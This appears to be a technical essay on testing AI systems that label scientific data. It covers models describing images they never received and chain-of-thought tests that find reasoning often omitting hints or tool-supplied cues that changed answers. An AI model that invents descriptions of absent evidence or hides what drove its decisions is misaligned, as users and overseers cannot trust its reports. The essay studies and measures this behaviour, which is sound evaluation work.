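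When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the model did worse with this notice in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image were present, and can then exploit patterns that it misses when deliberately guessing. They may be right, but the notice also asked the model to write out its reasons, which may have contributed to the drop, and they made the comparison with only one model. Either way, a tester who announces that the image is missing will probably underestimate how well the system can do without it.

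### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues summarise these comparisons with a ratio:

mirage score = N / W

where N is the accuracy without images and W the accuracy with them. A score near 1 means that images made little difference to accuracy.

The weakness of this ratio is that it gives credit for luck. Suppose a model answers 50% of four-option questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. It gets 25% right by guessing, so its mirage score is 0.5, although the text told it nothing. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, c, from both figures corrects this:

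corrected score = (N − c) / (W − c)

The model in the example then scores 0. The correction becomes unstable when W is close to c, so the two accuracies should always appear beside the score.

The next table applies both formulas to published results. MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, has five options per question, while MMMU-Pro and CrossPanel have four.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected |
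|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| CrossPanel, Qwen3.5-35B | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| CrossPanel, InternVL3.5-38B | 38.6% | 33.5% | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The correction lowers every score, but an effect remains because all the models did better than chance without images. InternVL3.5-38B gained only about five points from the images, and the confidence interval for that gain includes zero. Its mirage score is the highest in the table mainly because it read the figures poorly.

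By the counts in *Mirage* (Asadi et al.), Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. These figures also conflict with the paper's claim that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added.

For a curation system, c should be the score for always giving the most common label. In SpikeAgent's flexible-probe recording, experts labeled at least 63.1% of units as noise. If the system answered "noise" whenever it lacked a picture, its mirage score would be at least 0.631 / 0.868 = 0.73, even though it had no information about any unit.

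### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes questions that models can answer without the image. The tester first runs every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly. The tester then runs all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

With three models, this removed about three-quarters of each benchmark and left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. On those 240, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. Accuracy fell much less on MMMU-Pro, from 76.0% to 67.1% for GPT-5.1 and from 81.0% to 72.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

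B-Clean also deletes many questions through luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of questions, and B-Clean would remove all of them as compromised. Real models don't guess independently, but some of the deleted questions probably did require the image.

The remaining questions are not a fair sample either. GPT-5.1 got 37 of the 240 right, fewer than the roughly 48 expected from random guessing, probably because B-Clean keeps questions whose text leads the models to a wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer with the image, its score can drop below chance. The result suggests that seeing the image often failed to correct GPT-5.1's guess from the text, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reads an average microscope image.

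Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method supports comparisons only among the models used in the cleaning. Keeping all the units and publishing each unit's results with and without images is more useful for a laboratory with one curation system.

### Signs of a mirage inside the model

Comparing outputs does not settle whether a model that has the image is ignoring it. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal computations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They used probes, which are small classifiers used to predict some property of a run from the numbers the model computes during it.

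To train the probes, they needed examples of responses that used the image and responses that did not. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers were the same and the wording was similar, they labelled the response "mirage-like". If the model said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled its response with the image "non-mirage-like". They also paraphrased each question four times and looked for questions where different wordings produced responses in different classes. Training on these matched pairs made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

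The simplest probes of the models' main internal signal classified 57% to 75% of responses correctly, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses got 45% to 67% right. The internal signal thus contained some extra information, but the difference was sometimes small. For Ovis on one medical benchmark, the probe scored 68.0% and the word-only classifier scored 66.7%.

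A probe that compared the internal numbers from the runs with and without the image did much better, with 71% to 97% accuracy. Part of that accuracy may come from how the labels were made, because they were also based on comparing those two runs. Some labels may also be wrong. A model might guess "yes" without an X-ray and then correctly read "yes" from the X-ray, and its answer would still be labeled mirage-like.

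Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of something that isn't in the image and answers from that. To compare how much the text helps on different benchmarks, they define a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | no question)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A positive value means that the question text makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. VQA-RAD still produced many mirages, which the text alone does not easily explain, and its mirages were also the easiest to detect with probes.

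If there are two mechanisms, removing clues from the prompt would address only the first. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis, since they did not alter the internal signal to see whether the answers changed. Most laboratories could not use the probes, because commercial models such as those in SpikeAgent's tests do not give users access to their internal computations.

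### When an extra plot does not help

An ISI histogram shows the intervals between spikes, which an average waveform does not, so seeing both should help a curator. Lin and colleagues tested whether adding the histogram helped SpikeAgent. The table shows how closely each model agreed with the human experts when it received the waveform alone and when it also received the histogram.

| Model | Flexible probe, waveform alone | With histogram | Neuropixels, waveform alone | With histogram |
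|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.2% | 76.3% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44.7% | 38.6% | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

Agreement fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in two. Some changes were small. GPT-4o's fall of 5.3 points on the flexible-probe test amounts to two units if the test had 38, as its percentages suggest. But GPT-4 Turbo's fall on Neuropixels would be 22 of 130 units, which is hard to attribute to chance.

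That fall in agreement probably means the added histogram changed many of the model's labels, mostly for the worse. If the model had ignored the histogram, agreement should have stayed about the same. A tester therefore has to check separately whether a picture affects the decision and whether it improves it.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the histogram adds complexity that some models cannot handle. The short recordings may also be a cause, since a slow unit's histogram is nearly empty and may look irregular. A model could read that plot correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Testing the same units with histograms from a longer recording would help separate the two explanations.

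Lu and colleagues got a similar result when they gave models enlarged sections of a figure. On 57 questions, Qwen3.5-35B found and read the right value 29 times with the full figure and 30 times with the enlarged sections added. When they instead told it which object and condition to look for, without revealing the value, it succeeded 42 times. The enlarged sections helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, mainly when combined with the hint. For a histogram, telling the model to look for bars to the left of the 1.5-millisecond line might therefore help more than enlarging the plot.

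### Testing a pipeline

A laboratory can test its own pipeline by changing the image and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. It should use the same model, settings and interface as in routine work. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models acknowledged missing images more often in chat applications than through the programming interfaces that pipelines use.

| Change | What a sound system does | Sign of a fault |
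|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Reports the missing file and gives no label | A label with a description of the absent plot |
| Swap in another unit's image | Follows the new image, or reports that it conflicts with the figures in the prompt | The old label and description |
| Cover the decisive region | States that the region is unreadable, then uses other evidence or declines | A description of what was under the cover |
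| Change the colour, font or file format | Gives the same label as before | More label changes than on identical reruns |

The tester should remove the image but keep any sentence that refers to it, because a real upload failure would also leave that text in place. Without the test image, a model might describe one of the example pictures in SpikeAgent's prompt, so the tester should compare the description with those pictures too. If the system reports the missing image in all 60 trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 5%.

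Reporting a missing file should not depend on the model alone. A few lines of code can check that the file exists, opens and isn't blank before the model receives anything. The last check matters because a plotting script can fail and still save an empty pair of axes.

Swaps are most informative between units with clear and opposite labels. Suppose a tester swaps the waveform pictures of 50 obvious neurons and 50 obvious noise units, but leaves each unit's SNR in the prompt. If 90 labels change to match the new pictures, the pictures largely determine the decision. If only 10 change, the system is probably relying on the SNR values. The tester should then swap the pictures and SNR values together, which should reverse nearly all the labels. Swaps between two good units are also useful, because the label should stay the same while the description changes. A successful swap shows only that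 something in the picture mattered. To find out whether it was the feature named in the rationale, the tester has to edit that feature.

If the tester covers the first 1.5 milliseconds of an ISI histogram with a white box, the unit appears to have no violations, so a model that accepts it has read the altered plot correctly. A grey or hatched box avoids this problem. In other copies, the tester should also cover an empty corner with a box of the same size, to check that the box itself isn't changing the labels.

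Any comparison needs a baseline from identical reruns. If 6 of 100 labels change between two identical runs and 9 change after the tester recolours the curve, the colour probably makes little difference. If 30 change, the colour is probably affecting the labels, which is a fault. The tester has to count changes in individual labels, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same when many labels change. When Lu and colleagues rearranged the answer options, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy stayed between 66.8% and 67.6%, but its answers changed on 82 of 247 questions.

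## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

In the counterfactual test described earlier, the tester changes a cited feature, such as the SNR, and reruns the system. A result from one unit proves little, so the tester changes the SNR in many units and compares those whose rationales cited it with those whose rationales did not.

### Editing the cited feature

In an invented example, a system rejects 200 units. The rationale cites a low SNR for 80 of them and only other reasons for the remaining 120. The tester raises the SNR of all 200 to a value typical of accepted units and reruns the system.

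| Rationale | Units | Label changes to Good | Label stays at Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the SNR | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 (25%) |
| Does not cite the SNR | 120 | 54 (45%) | 66 (55%) |

The label changes 30 percentage points more often when the rationale cited the SNR. The 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/80 + 0.45 × 0.55/120) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.13

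so the true difference probably lies between 17 and 43 points. The rationales do carry some information about when the SNR mattered.

The 45% is less reassuring, because for 54 units a higher SNR was enough to reverse the decision even though the rationale never mentioned it. The edit reversed 114 decisions in total, and the rationales had cited the SNR in only 60 of them (53%). A scientist who assumed the SNR was fine whenever a rationale didn't mention it would be wrong nearly half the time.

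Some of the 54 may not be true omissions. A few labels probably changed by chance. Others may have changed because a taller peak made up for a different fault. A reviewer that gives an overall score might accept an odd shape if the signal is strong. In that case, the odd shape was a real but incomplete reason.

The 30-point difference could also arise because the units whose rationales cite the SNR are closer to the borderline, so that any improvement would change their labels. To check this, the tester returns to the same 80 units and edits a feature that their rationales did not cite, such as the share of ISI violations. The two edits should be of similar size, for instance one standard deviation of each feature across the recording. If correcting the violations changes 16 of the 80 labels, against 60 for the SNR, the rationales cited the feature that mattered more. If it changes 56, the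 violations mattered almost as much as the SNR, even though the rationales did not cite them. This comparison only works for units that have violations to correct.

### Making a sound edit

If a new SNR value in the prompt contradicts the waveform picture, the tester can't tell whether the model ignored the value or gave the picture more weight. The tester can avoid this by editing the recording itself, then recomputing the numbers and redrawing the plots with the original spike times. The invented unit described earlier has a peak of 41 microvolts over noise of 12, so its SNR is 3.4. Adding 0.6 times its average waveform to the voltage trace at each spike raises the peak to about 66 microvolts without changing the background noise, so the SNR becomes 5.5.

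Edits can also produce data that no electrode would record, and a model's response to an impossible waveform is weak evidence of how it responds to real ones. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier editing method, applied to breast cancer records, produced medically inconsistent records. They used pairs of similar real records instead. For spikes, the tester can keep each edit within the range found in the same recording and also compare pairs of real units that differ mainly in SNR. The real pairs look natural but always differ in other small ways, so each method can be used to check the other's results.

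Random variation is a particular problem with rejected units, because the tester selected them after they failed, and some failed by chance. Rerunning the unedited units too helps correct for this. If 6% of them pass on a second run, about 7 of the 54 unexplained changes are probably due to chance, and the 45% falls to about 39%. Running each version of a unit ten times is better still, because a fall from nine Noise labels to two is much stronger evidence than a single changed label.

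Testing which of two correlated features a model uses requires edits that change one and leave the other fixed. Raising the peak raises both the SNR and the absolute amplitude, so it doesn't show which of them the model uses. Multiplying the whole trace by 1.6 raises the peak to 66 microvolts and the noise to 19, but leaves the SNR at 3.4. Reducing the noise to 7.5 microvolts raises the SNR to 5.5 and leaves the peak at 41. If only multiplying the trace changes the label, the model is judging by amplitude, even if it writes about SNR. All the plots must use the same axis range, or multiplying the trace would change only the numbers on the axis.

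The 20 units whose rationales cited the SNR and whose labels stayed at Noise may have had another fault that was also enough for rejection. The tester corrects the other fault alone, then both faults together. If the label changes only when both are corrected, each fault was sufficient and citing the SNR was accurate. If correcting the other fault alone changes the label, the SNR was not needed for the rejection. If neither correction changes the label, the reason is something the tester hasn't edited yet, possibly the wording of the prompt.

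### Planted cues

Editing tests whether a cited reason mattered. Testers can also plant a cue to check whether the rationale mentions a factor they know mattered. They run the system normally, then run it again with a cue that should be irrelevant. If a decision changes in the direction the cue suggests, its rationale should mention the cue.

In a spike-sorting test, the cue might be a line stating that a previous analyst had marked the unit as noise. Suppose that adding this line changes the AI's label to Noise for 50 of 200 units it had accepted, and that 15 of the 50 rationales mention the analyst, so the admission rate is 30%. If 10 of the 200 labels would have changed on a rerun without the line, the cue probably caused only about 40 of the changes, and the admission rate rises to about 38% (15 of 40).

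Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the worked examples in the prompt, and the written reasoning did not always match what had driven the answer, according to the summary in Garcia's *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026). In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues studied reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are now old models.

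Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's stated opinion or information about how the answer would be graded. The total of 41,832 runs matches each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each kind. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%). The rates differ so much between models that a laboratory cannot assume one for the model it uses.

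A tester also has to decide which text to score. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking text with the answer the user reads, to check whether both mention the same influences. A curation report usually contains only the answer, so the answer is the text to score, even if the thinking text mentions influences that the answer omits.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions with no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. They placed this evidence, with identical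 wording, in either the user's message or a tool's output.

Gema and colleagues required more than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They report three rates:

CFR = answers that follow the cue / all answers with a cue

VCR = answers that follow the cue and state the decision to do so / answers that follow the cue

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

UAR is the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without saying so. If 50% of cued answers follow the cue and 40% of those say so, UAR is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

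All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them, though in some cases because they became less open about the user's cues. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

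This is a concern for curation agents because they get much of their information from tools. A note in a data folder that calls a recording "bad" could affect an agent's labels in the same way, and these results suggest that the agent would be less likely to acknowledge the note's influence in its reasoning than if the comment had come from the user.

The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would appear to follow the cue half the time. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue, but between 43% and 58% of the remaining answers followed the cue, and some of those matches may be coincidences. In a coincidental match, the model did not decide to follow the cue, so it has no such decision to report. If cues from tools had less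 real influence, coincidences would make up more of their matches, which could account for part of the gap. The rates also depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge for the published figures, and a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave a higher VCR for every model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to planted-cue tests in general, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. It takes cases that failed the planted-cue test, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is a fair correction to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. It doesn't help a scientist who needs to know that a folder name influenced the labels, because reasoning can contribute to an answer and still leave out the decisive influence.

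Mayne and colleagues object that these tests depend on the cue changing models' answers, which happens less and less as models get stronger. If a cue changes only 3 of 200 labels, the admission rate is based on only three rationales. The tester should always publish how many labels changed. A low number is a good sign about the system, but it leaves the rationales untested.

### Truncating and corrupting the chain of thought

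When a model writes its reasoning before the label, as SpikeAgent's reviewers do, a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the label changes to match. This test doesn't apply to ICVision, which writes the label first.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the main versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model produce 100 samples of reasoning for each question, split each sample into sentences, and asked the model to answer after seeing none of the sentences, then one, then two, and so on. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued the reasoning from there. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

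They plotted the share of unchanged answers against the amount of reasoning kept and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means cutting the reasoning never changed the answer.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
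| University subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model depended on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so accuracy gains are a poor guide to whether a model uses its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra length alone doesn't explain the gains from reasoning. Larger models mostly depended less on their reasoning. These results are for a 2023 model, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to test curation separately.

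*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar contrast in eight newer open-weight models on seven benchmarks. The reasoning was cut at the point where the model seemed to have committed to an answer. The cut removed mostly padding on simple tasks, but it removed useful work on tasks that needed more computation. Judging an obvious noise unit from a picture is probably like the simple tasks, so a tester should expect more padding there than for borderline units.

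*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns truncation into a finer score:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, p_k is the probability the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. A CIR of 0 means the model was equally sure of its answer no matter how much of the reasoning it had. The score detects changes in confidence that don't change the label, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

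Tests that corrupt a model's reasoning can mislead when the reasoning ends by stating the answer. Garcia showed this with school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the closing line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, which shows that the model had mostly been copying that line. When Garcia kept the reasoning correct but put a wrong answer at the end, models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%.

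Garcia tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be small in the models that laboratories use, but it is still easy to guard against. Garcia recommends running the model without any reasoning, recording where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every position instead of one. For SpikeAgent, the tester would also remove any sentence that gives the score or label before editing the rest.

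An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculated a triangle's side as 16 instead of 13, then used the correct value in the next step without comment. A reviewer might do the same if a tester changed "an SNR of 3.71" to "an SNR of 5.71" in its reasoning, because the correct figure is still in the prompt. Going back to the data would be sensible, but the test would count it against the model.

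A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. In another case from the same review, a prompt hinted that the answer was 4, and the model produced an intermediate value of 0.8 that made the calculation come out at 4. Removing that step might well change the answer, although the step existed only to justify the hint. Truncation shows whether the explanation's text contributed to the label, but the tester still needs to edit the data to find out whether the features described in the text contributed too.

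### Predicting decisions from the rationale

Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next, using the normalised gain defined earlier. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other models acted as observers.

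Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The result was similar when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, since nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit on prediction by running two models many times. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%, whereas the gain from its explanations was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the gains were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall, and a curation test should estimate the same limit from repeated runs.

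The gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The average also includes misleading explanations. Between 5% and 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and the smallest models were at the upper end of that range. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in radiation therapy, but no more common than usual when they differed in the degree of malignancy, the feature that influenced the predictions most. A laboratory could use the same breakdown to find which features its rationales describe badly.

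For spike sorting, the tester would collect pairs of real units from one recording that differ in one or two features. An observer would predict the second unit's label, first without seeing the rationale for the first unit's label and then after reading it. This takes less work than editing recordings, and it tests all the features at once. But it can't separate the effects of correlated features, so it works best for finding weak spots that the tester then examines by editing recordings.

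### Asking a model what missing evidence would change

Models can also make claims about evidence they don't have. For example, a model shown only a waveform picture might write that the picture is enough to reject the unit. Javadov and colleagues tested such claims in September 2026 by making each model commit to an answer in advance.

In one task, the model listed a film's genres from its plot summary, without seeing the poster. In the same response, it said whether the summary was sufficient and which genres it would list if it also had the poster. A separate run then gave it both. Comparing the first list with the predicted one showed whether the model expected the poster to change its answer, and comparing it with the list from the separate run showed whether the answer did change. Other runs withheld the summary instead of the poster.

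The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, four from the Qwen3.5 family and four from the Gemma 4 family. The film task used 625 plot summaries. In two mathematical tasks, with 384 and 128 problems, the text and the image contained the same information. The fourth task had 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views divided into two sets of three. For each task, the table gives the median over the ten models and both choices of which input to withhold.

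| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Called the evidence insufficient | Share of changed answers flagged beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Symmetry of functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Flow through networks | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 58.6% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, answers changed more often than the models predicted. In the other two, no answer changed. Predicting no change was reasonable for the mathematical tasks, because the second input added no information. These predictions were still wrong because the models read graphs and drawings less well than text.

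When a model called its evidence insufficient, it was often right. In the driving task, a median of 100% of these flags were correct, although the evidence was insufficient in only 28.7% of all cases. In the film task, the median was 77.6%, only slightly above the 70.1% expected from random flags.

The film figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a list with one genre added or dropped counted as a different answer. Under a looser rule that tolerated small differences, the eight open-weight models changed 62.9% of their answers and had predicted they would change 6.5%. Under a very loose rule, the gap was smaller but remained, with 22.1% changed and 0.4% predicted.

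Asking for a self-report also affected the answers. Among the open-weight models, it changed the genre list for about 60% of films even when the evidence stayed the same. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the plain prompt on both sides and still found changes in 60.6% of cases. This rules out the prompt as the explanation, but they acknowledge that the models' general instability could still explain the changes. A run with an irrelevant second input, such as another film's poster, would help test this. If it changed nearly as many answers, the missing poster would explain little of the effect.

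The wording of the question also affected the models' predictions. The original prompt included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that instruction for two of the larger models, predicted change in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual 68.8%. All the main runs had thinking mode switched off. Switching it on for two small Gemma models hardly affected the overall gap, but nobody has tested the larger models that way.

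Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both the summary and the poster and asked what they would have answered from each alone. The models' responses implied that they needed both in 14.3% of cases. When tested with each source alone, they didn't reach their original answer from either one in 38.0% of cases. The models were better at locating evidence in the driving scenes. When they credited a single set of cameras, that set contained the relevant view in 97.3% of cases.

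A laboratory could run this test on SpikeAgent in an afternoon. Each reviewer would judge the waveform alone, predict the label it would give if it also had the ISI histogram, and then receive the histogram. A second copy of the waveform would serve as the irrelevant input.

### When another model writes the explanation

In Kamalov's October 2026 dementia study, one model predicted whether a patient would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months, and a separate language model only described that prediction. To test such a description, the tester has to change the patient's data and rerun the model that made the prediction.

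Kamalov used data from 307 patients who had taken every test. He hid the results of four tests (a structural brain scan, a scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test) in every possible combination, had the model predict from the remaining data, and then restored the hidden results to see what changed. He compared five ways of handling the gaps, including filling in averages and leaving the missing test out of the model's input.

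Shapley values divided the credit for each prediction among the types of test. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the prediction when it joins every possible combination of the other inputs. Kamalov then measured how much credit went to tests the patient never had:

phantom share = Σ |φ_k| over missing tests / Σ |φ_k| over all tests

where φ_k is the Shapley value of test k. The average was 12% to 23%, as mentioned earlier, and with all four tests missing it reached 28% to 45%. None of the five methods avoided the problem. Filling in averages seemed to, with a share of exactly 0, but only because the calculation used the same averages as its baseline. With a baseline drawn from real patients, the share was 18%. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore state the baseline.

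Three Qwen2.5 language models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then wrote reports from these values. Each model wrote 12,800 reports, describing 40 patients under 16 combinations of missing tests, five ways of filling the gaps and four kinds of prompt.

Telling the models which tests were missing greatly reduced the simplest errors. The Qwen models acknowledged missing tests 48% of the time without this information and 88% with it. The share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged 90% of missing tests without being told. The instruction also led smaller models to sometimes report a test as missing when the patient had taken it. This never happened with a template that had a field for missing tests, which the model could fill with "none".

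The hardest statements were about what a missing test would add. Kamalov counted a test as changing the assessment if restoring it moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10. The table shows how often the reports were right.

| Prompt | Three Qwen models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit values only | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Template to fill in | 40.5% | 81.5% |
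| Template, with false claims sent back | 69.4% | 99.9% |

These figures also need a baseline. Kamalov's counts show that most restored tests did not move the prediction by 0.10, so a rule that always answered "would not change" would have been right for about 74% of the Qwen models' claims and 83% of Claude's across all four prompts. Only Claude's checked reports beat that baseline, and their 99.9% mostly measures the checking, because a model that learns its claim was false can reverse it.

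The models could not determine the right answer because their input did not describe what the predicting model would do with another test. Kamalov recommends generating these statements from reruns or leaving them out. The same applies to a language model that explains the labels of a random forest in a spike-sorting pipeline. It can report the metrics, but a claim that the unit would have passed with a higher SNR should come from rerunning the forest.

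Kamalov also reports that phantom credit carried over into the text, and that the odds of a claim citing a missing test doubled as the phantom share rose from 0% to 100%. A more realistic rise of 10 percentage points would increase the odds by about 7%, which is small compared with the effect of naming the missing tests in the prompt.

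## Expert review of the reasoning

Editing the data can show whether a feature changed an AI system's decision, but not whether it should have. For example, an edit could confirm that the system rejected a unit because it was silent for 40 minutes, but only someone who knows how neurons behave would know to object to that rule. Researchers therefore ask specialists to read the rationales and judge the reasoning.

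A specialist with the data can check the facts a rationale states, including visual ones that a program can't easily measure, and judge whether they support the conclusion. For example, the rationale "The source is elongated, so it is not a star" needs both checks. The source may be round, or it may look elongated because the telescope shook, in which case it could still be a star.

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, reviewers cannot tell what determined an output by reading the rationale for it. High ratings are therefore evidence that the rationale's facts are accurate and its reasoning is valid, but not that it is faithful.

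### Astronomers rating Gemini's explanations

Astronomers find transients, which are exploding stars and other short-lived or changing objects, by photographing the same patch of sky repeatedly. Software subtracts an older reference image from the new one, and whatever has changed remains in the difference image. Many of these apparent changes are artefacts. A cosmic ray that strikes the detector leaves a sharp streak, and two badly aligned images leave a spot that is half black and half white. Each candidate therefore needs a label, real or bogus. Neural networks trained for this task commonly exceed 98% accuracy, but they return only a number, without an explanation.

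Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old, to classify candidates from three sky surveys as real sources or artefacts. For each survey, the prompt contained written instructions and 15 examples, each with the new, reference and difference images, a label and an expert's explanation. Gemini's accuracy was 91.9% on ATLAS, 93.4% on MeerLICHT and 94.1% on Pan-STARRS. On MeerLICHT it found 98.7% of the real sources, but about one in eight of the candidates it classified as real was an artefact.

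Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's explanations for 200 randomly chosen MeerLICHT candidates. A score of 0 meant a complete hallucination, 3 meant mostly correct with some errors, and 5 meant perfectly coherent. The mean score was above 4. The raters agreed completely on about 120 of the candidates, and on the rest their scores had a median standard deviation of 0.6. Explanations of correct classifications tended to score higher than explanations of wrong ones.

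This is good evidence that Gemini usually described the images well. But the scale doesn't separate description from inference, so a rater had no clear way to score an accurate description that led to the wrong conclusion. We would also expect some of the agreement by chance, because most scores were 4 or 5. Stoppa and colleagues don't state how many of the 12 astronomers rated each candidate, and complete agreement means much less between two people than between twelve.

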